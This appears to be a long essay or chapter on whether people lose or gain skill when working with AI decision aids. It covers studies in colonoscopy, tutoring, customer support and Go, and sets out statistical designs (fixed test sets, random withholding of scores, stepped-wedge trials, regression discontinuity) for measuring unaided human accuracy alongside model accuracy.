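People who stop practising a skill because a model helps them may lose it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

At the end of 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

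| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

In examinations without AI, the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval, 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

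A real loss of skill would explain these figures, but so would other changes at the centres. The dates determined which patients were examined with AI but not when each centre introduced it, so the first two rows give only an ordinary before-and-after comparison. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment missed.

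The last row adds to the doubt because the detection rate with AI was lower than the rate before any AI, although randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. Something that affected all examinations, such as workload or the mix of patients, could have lowered both later figures. A loss of skill could also have lowered both if the doctors had become worse at finding what the system failed to mark. Figures for the same months from similar centres without AI would help separate these explanations.

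Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than an ability. Someone used to waiting for the AI to draw a box on the screen may search less actively when the AI is off. Three months is a short time for an expert to forget what an adenoma looks like. A few reminders might restore a habit, while a lost ability would need retraining. The study gives hospitals a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors find adenomas without AI, but it is a weak basis for predicting how much their detection rate will fall.

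### The same model as a crutch and as a tutor

A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that help can hinder learning, though the participants were students, not experienced professionals. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave almost a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics problems to practise (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Some worked without AI, some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some used a tutoring version that had teachers' hints and was instructed not to give away the answer. All the students then took an exam without AI.

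| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | No significant difference |

From the first column alone, the school would have concluded that both versions worked. Both used the same underlying model, so the harm came from how it helped. The tutoring version avoided that harm, but its students, who did far better in practice, had no advantage on the exam.

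### People who improved with a strong system

Some people have become better at their work after using a strong AI system. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

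During the assistant's outages, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned some of its advice, much of which came from the conversations of the company's best agents.

Professional Go players are a more striking case, because they are not allowed to consult a computer during a game. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. After programs began to beat the best humans in 2016, players made clearly better moves and more often played moves that nobody had tried before. The researchers used a strong program to rate the moves, so copying its style would count as improvement. That is a minor objection in Go, since the programs win, but it would be a serious one in lending, where nobody can show that the model's way of assessing a bakery is the best.

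Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, used digital records to study a group of professional traders working with a machine-learning system that also traded. The traders and the system seem to have learned from each other, and together they could outperform either trading alone. This was a single case, and the result depended on how the organisation assigned roles and passed on knowledge.

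Go players and traders have unusually good feedback. After a game, a player can use the program to evaluate any move, including moves she did not play. A trader can look up the later price of a share she decided not to buy. A loan officer has neither advantage, so she is less likely to improve just by working with a good model.

### When to teach and when to help

The higher the stakes, the stronger the case for helping rather than teaching. A doctor with a patient in immediate danger should get the information she can use best now, even if she learns nothing from it. But people can also learn from past cases, where their mistakes don't harm real patients or borrowers. A lender can take 200 old loans with known outcomes, ask an officer to judge each one, and show her the result at once. In two days she gets feedback that would take more than a year to arrive from new loans, and nobody loses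 any money. The live system can then be designed mainly to help.

The value of teaching an officer depends as much on how many similar cases she will decide afterwards as on the stakes. A mistake she would make every week is worth correcting even if that takes some effort, but a type of loan she sees twice a year is usually better left to the model. An officer who leaves after 18 months sees final outcomes only for the one-year loans she made in her first six months, and has little time left to use them. Where staff turnover is high, practice on old loans in the first week is therefore much more valuable than feedback on new ones.

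The strongest reason to teach people is that they will sometimes have to decide without the model. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications a year, and officers who only receive help make wrong predictions in 5% of cases with the model and 25% without it. Teaching them raises the error rate from 5% to 8% for the first 1,000 applications, which adds 30 errors, but lowers their unaided error rate to 12%. They then make 13 fewer errors for every 100 applications they handle alone, so after about 230 of these the teaching has prevented as many errors as it added. If the model failed completely, the lender would handle that many applications in less than nine days.

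People also need to be able to judge alone if they are expected to notice when the model is wrong. A lender that keeps loan officers as a check on its model needs them to be able to assess a loan without it, even if the system never goes down. If the officers only confirm the model's answers, or if the law requires only a signature, the case for teaching them is much weaker, but the lender should then stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

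## Testing whether the people and the model have improved

An organisation that relies on its staff to catch a model's mistakes needs to know how well they judge without the model. It can't learn this from the accuracy of decisions they make with the model's help. Suppose a clinic measures accuracy in three ways at the start and end of a year.

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with the model | 80% | 86% | +6 points |
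| Model alone | 78% | 86% | +8 points |
| Doctors alone | 75% | 70% | −5 points |

At the start, doctors using the model read 20 more X-rays per 1,000 correctly than the model would have alone. By the end, they added nothing to its accuracy, and when the model was down they would misread 50 more X-rays per 1,000 than they would have at the start. A manager who saw only the first row would conclude that the doctors had improved.

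The table doesn't show whether the doctors are accepting every answer or whether the model caused their decline. They could be fixing 30 of the model's errors per 1,000 X-rays and changing 30 of its right answers to wrong ones. The decline may instead have come from harder X-rays or the departure of the best doctors. Usage records wouldn't settle either question. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that such records contain tasks and outputs but don't show whether people have become more capable of working independently.

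### The same cases under each condition

The clinic can rule out a change in the mix of patients by testing everyone on a fixed set of X-rays. It needs the true outcome for each X-ray from a source other than its own doctors or the model, such as a detailed scan. Doctors judge the X-rays without the model, with the old version, and with the new version. The clinic also scores each version of the model by itself.

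| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 75% | 70% |
| Doctors with the old version | 80% | 76% |
| Doctors with the new version | – | 86% |
| Old version alone | 78% | 78% |
| New version alone | – | 86% |

The second row is the most informative because the cases and the model version are the same at both dates, so the drop from 80% to 76% comes from the doctors. The six-point rise in assisted accuracy is therefore a ten-point gain from the new version (76% to 86%) minus a four-point loss from the doctors. If the second row had risen to 83%, that would have meant the doctors had learned to use the model better even as their unaided judgement declined. The clinic should run the old-version test just before it releases the new version, because doctors who have adapted to the new one may be out of practice with the old.

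It should also report separately how many fractures the doctors find and how many healthy patients they clear. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* shows that one can improve without the other. Three radiologists looking for a bowel obstruction in children's X-rays found 49.7% of the cases without the model and 47.6% with it, although the model alone found 81.7%. But the share of healthy children they correctly cleared rose from 77.1% to 93%, above the model's own 81.7%. The radiologists apparently used the model to dismiss false alarms and ignored much of what it found.

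Tests of this kind can be small. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight radiology residents assess 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the process. A test needs more cases to detect a modest change in yes-or-no answers.

### How many cases the test needs

When the same doctors judge the same cases twice, only the cases where their answer goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, reveal a change. Let *b* be the share they got right only the first time and *c* the share they got right only the second time. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a protocol for a dental trial, gives the standard formula for the number of cases:

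$$n=\frac{\left(z_1\sqrt{b+c}+z_2\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

With *z*₁ at 1.96, the test has a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. With *z*₂ at 0.84, it has an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose the doctors get 10% of the cases right only at the start and 5% right only at the end, a fall of five points:

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.15}+0.84\sqrt{0.1475}\right)^2}{0.05^2}\approx 468$$

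*Diagnostic and therapeutic yield of a patient-controlled portable EEG device*, a protocol for a study of home brain monitoring, also gets 468 from the same assumptions.

The answer depends heavily on how consistent the doctors are. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the share of cases on which two sets of results can differ. For a fall from 75% to 70%, that share can range from 5% to 40%.

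| Cases that go from right to wrong or back | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% (every change is for the worse) | 155 |
| 15% | 468 |
| 20% | 625 |
| 40% (the two sets of answers are unrelated) | 1,252 |

A pilot in which doctors read 50 cases twice, a few weeks apart, would give a rough idea of which row applies. If the clinic used different cases on each date, it would need about 1,250 each time. These figures are for overall accuracy, so to detect a five-point change in the share of fractures found, the clinic would need the same number of X-rays that show fractures.

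Ten doctors can share the 468 cases, so that each judges about 47 per condition. At the end of the year there are three conditions, and the clinic can give each X-ray to three doctors, one for each condition, so that nobody sees it twice. Each doctor would then do 141 readings, which would take seven and a half hours at the pace of the radiologists in Fogliato's experiment, about 190 seconds an image. Having all ten doctors read the same 47 X-rays would not replace 468 different cases, because an X-ray that is hard for one doctor is usually hard for the others. The result describes the group, since 47 cases are far too few to show whether one doctor has changed. If some doctors improve while others get worse, the clinic needs more doctors as well as more cases.

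### Keeping the test from becoming familiar

People may remember test cases, particularly if someone tells them the answers. The clinic should keep the test set separate from the old cases it uses for teaching, and give doctors only their total scores. It can also set aside a random fifth of the test cases at the start and first use them a year later. If the doctors do clearly better on the repeated X-rays than on the new ones, they probably remember the repeated ones.

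The model must never train on the test cases, or on other images from the same patients. Even then, its developers can gradually fit it to the test. Suppose they try 20 versions that are all truly 80% accurate. On 468 cases, the luckiest would score about 83% if the versions' errors were unrelated, and the developers would pick that one. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) examines ways to limit this problem by telling developers only whether a version passed and adjusting the pass mark for repeated attempts. A clinic could easily have someone outside the development team hold the cases and report only whether each version passed.

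### Withholding the score at random

Doctors may try harder in a test than in their daily work, so an organisation also needs evidence from daily work. It can, for example, hide the model's score in randomly chosen cases. Decisions made during outages are also unaided, but they may not be typical. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) suggests measuring people's skill both on tasks set aside to be done without AI and on tasks where the AI fails.

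Random withholding also avoids part of the selective-labels problem. Suppose a lender shows officers the score for 1,000 applications and hides it for another 1,000. The officers approve 600 in each group. Sixty of the borrowers approved without the score default, compared with 45 of those approved with it. Because the lender split the applications at random, each group should contain about the same number of applicants who would default. The officers with the score must therefore have refused about 15 more of them. Since they refused the same number of applicants overall, they also refused about 15 fewer who would have repaid. Showing the score prevented about 30 errors per 1,000 applications, and the lender can work this out without knowing the error rate in either group.

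Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this reasoning to a bail court in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about 1,900 hearings, the court randomly showed or withheld a risk assessment that recommended either cash bail or release without payment. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible. The judge's error rate did not change, so a court that tracked only agreement might have mistaken the rise for a sign of success. Following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have reoffended.

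The method assumes that the score affects the outcome only through the decision. This assumption fails if, for example, a borrower hears about a bad score and changes her behaviour. The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect the decision in the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) explains why this second assumption is doubtful. A decision-maker who sees a score in only some cases may ignore it to keep her decisions consistent. She may also respond less to scores after many high-risk warnings, or after learning that a score was wrong.

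Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, calculate the resulting error for a simple case in which people follow the model more as they get used to it. Over a long trial, the estimated benefit of showing every score is too low by

$$(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta$$

where *p* is the share of cases with a visible score, μ the model's accuracy and β the rise in how often people would follow the model if they saw it every time. If half the scores are visible, the model is right 85% of the time and β is 20 points, the trial understates the benefit by 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or seven points. People who see half the scores acquire only half the habit.

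They also keep practising on the other half, so the trial could miss a loss of skill that constant use would cause. Hiding 5% of scores would disturb normal work less. But to detect a five-point fall in unaided accuracy between two periods, the clinic would need about 1,250 hidden scores in each period, which would take 25,000 cases per period.

### Introducing the model in stages

An organisation can avoid mixing the two kinds of case by randomising people or sites. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the model, in random order. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* (Heinzen, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for such a trial at the Mayo Clinic, with 42 care teams in nine clusters and seven steps of 42 days. *IMplementing Predictive Analytics towards efficient COPD Treatments (IMPACT)*, a trial protocol for patients with chronic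 lung disease, randomises lung specialists instead of patients because doctors who have learned from a model may also treat their other patients differently.

More sites have the model in later months, so any general improvement over the year can look like an effect of the model. The analysis therefore has to compare sites with and without the model in the same month, which is valid only if they would otherwise have followed similar trends. Staff who move between sites, or talk to colleagues elsewhere, weaken the comparison.

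An ordinary stepped-wedge trial can't show what happens to people's own skill, because nobody who gets the model has it taken away. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes adding skill tests before the model is introduced and tests without it afterwards. A separate randomised training programme could then show whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline. Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" makes removing the model part of the trial. Some people always have the model, some never do, some start at staggered dates and some stop at staggered dates. If the model's version stays the same throughout, accuracy in month 12 of such a trial might be as follows.

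| Doctors who | Accuracy in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had the model | 76% |
| Get it for the first time this month | 82% |
| Have had it all year | 86% |
| Had it until last month | 70% |

The model immediately raises accuracy by six points (82 − 76), and a year of getting used to it adds another four (86 − 82). That year also lowers accuracy without the model by six points (76 − 70). If accuracy without the model was 75% at the start, a before-and-after comparison would show a loss of only five points, because it would miss the one point that people would have gained from a year of ordinary practice.

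This design needs many people. In one set of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall benefit more accurately than random withholding when habits changed a lot, and more than 833 when habits changed half as much. Withholding scores case by case can't separate the effects in the table without further assumptions, however many people take part. A clinic with ten doctors would do better to rely on the fixed test set. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with people's changing behaviour.

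### When the model changes during the test

The results of all these designs are harder to interpret if the organisation retrains the model during the test. Statisticians usually assume that the treatment one case receives doesn't affect any other case. Retraining breaks this assumption because the outcomes of early cases change the model, which then changes how people handle later cases.

Suppose a lender tests version 5 against version 4 on random halves of its applications and retrains both on all the loans. Version 5 leads officers to approve seasonal businesses that version 4 would have rejected. When those businesses repay, version 4 trains on the results and gives similar businesses lower risk scores. The two versions become more alike, and the test understates version 5's advantage. Brennan and Lin (2023) call this "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests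 of Recommendation Algorithms*, and found it in a large test on a global recommender system. One remedy is to train each version only on cases from its own half, which leaves each with less data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead trains each version on all the data but weights the cases to match those the version would have produced on its own.

In a staggered introduction, the last sites receive a version of the model trained on data from the first sites. The simplest solution is to freeze the model until the trial ends. If that would take too long, the organisation can test the whole updating procedure instead of one version. It then needs separate groups of sites, each with its own copy of the model.

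Another design needs no randomisation and still works when the model is updated. If a hospital refers every patient whose score is above a threshold, patients just above and just below it are nearly alike except for the referral, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold is a good estimate of the referral's effect. This method, called regression discontinuity, ordinarily requires a fixed model and threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models and thresholds that change.

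The method calculates the score each patient would have had under every version of the model used in the study. Suppose two patients both score 12% on version 1 and 17% on version 2. The first arrives when the hospital uses version 1 with a threshold of 10%, and is referred. The second arrives when it uses version 2 with a threshold of 18%, and isn't referred. The two patients are comparable because their scores match on both versions, and the update is the reason only one was referred. The method then fits one curve to the outcomes of referred patients and another to those of the rest, and measures the gap between the curves at the current threshold.

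In a simulation with 3,000 patients and a changing threshold, the method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true figure of 24.7. It was less accurate when the model itself changed, estimating an effect of 13.2 points when the true effect was 9.0. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise waiting before the first update and keeping updates small and infrequent.

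The hospital must be able to reconstruct the earlier scores, expected outcomes must change smoothly with them, and staff must not adjust a patient's data to push her over the threshold. The method also assumes that the patients and the effect of referral stay the same throughout the study, which is false if doctors get better at preventive care. It measures only the effect of referral on patients near the threshold, so it can show that acting on the score helps them, but not whether anyone's judgement has improved.

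### Warning signs in routine data

Between formal tests, an organisation has to rely on figures it collects anyway. Several common patterns have both a harmless and a harmful explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Harmful explanation | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall to zero | The model's remaining errors are ones its users couldn't catch | Users have stopped looking | Hide the score in a random sample, and see whether users catch errors they would otherwise have accepted |
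| Model and users agree more | Both have moved closer to the truth | They have adopted each other's mistakes | Establish the true outcome for a random sample of cases on which they agree |
| The model seems to predict too many events after launch | Staff act on its warnings and prevent the events | Its probabilities are too high | Compare predictions with events in a random control group that has no score |
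| AUC stays the same but outcomes get worse | Sicker patients are arriving, and the model ranks them as well as before | Actions based on the score are harming patients | Compare outcomes with a random control group over the same months |

The innocent explanation for the first sign is less plausible when the model makes more errors. The clinic's new version is wrong on 140 of every 1,000 X-rays. If doctors never override it, they pass on all 140 errors, and they could probably have caught at least some of them.

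Each check works only if the system, not the doctors, picks the sample or control group at random.

### What field audits have measured

Field audits that score people and models separately over several years are rare outside weather forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center publishes one every year. It compares its official forecasts, which forecasters prepare with the help of computer models, with those models' own forecasts for the same storms. To allow for easy and difficult seasons, it measures skill against a simple baseline that knows only the storm's recent movement and how past storms behaved:

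$$\text{skill}=100\times\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b}$$

Here *e_b* is the baseline's error and *e_f* is the forecast's. A forecast that is 40 miles off when the baseline is 100 miles off has a skill of 60%.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the official track forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025 beat nearly all the models. The exception was Google DeepMind's model, which was slightly more accurate up to three days ahead. By early September 2026, that model was also beating the official track forecasts for the season so far, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The audit shows how much, if anything, forecasters add to the models, but not how well they would forecast without them.

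A longer record suggests that the accuracy of people using a model can closely follow the model's own accuracy. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) compared forecasters' yearly scores for heavy rain from 1993 to 2012 with those of two American weather models, and found correlations of 0.91 and 0.88. The forecasters still scored 20–40% better than either model. But they did not beat the best available combination of models after a program had corrected the combination's known biases. Much of the long rise in the forecasters' scores therefore reflects better models, and the record isn't enough to tell whether their own judgement improved.

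*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study, with direct evidence about doctors' unaided skill after exposure to AI. That study covered only the first three months after the AI system was introduced and did not score the system by itself. The Wisconsin trial compared the judge alone, the judge with the risk assessment, and the assessment alone, but the published comparison does not track how each changed over time.
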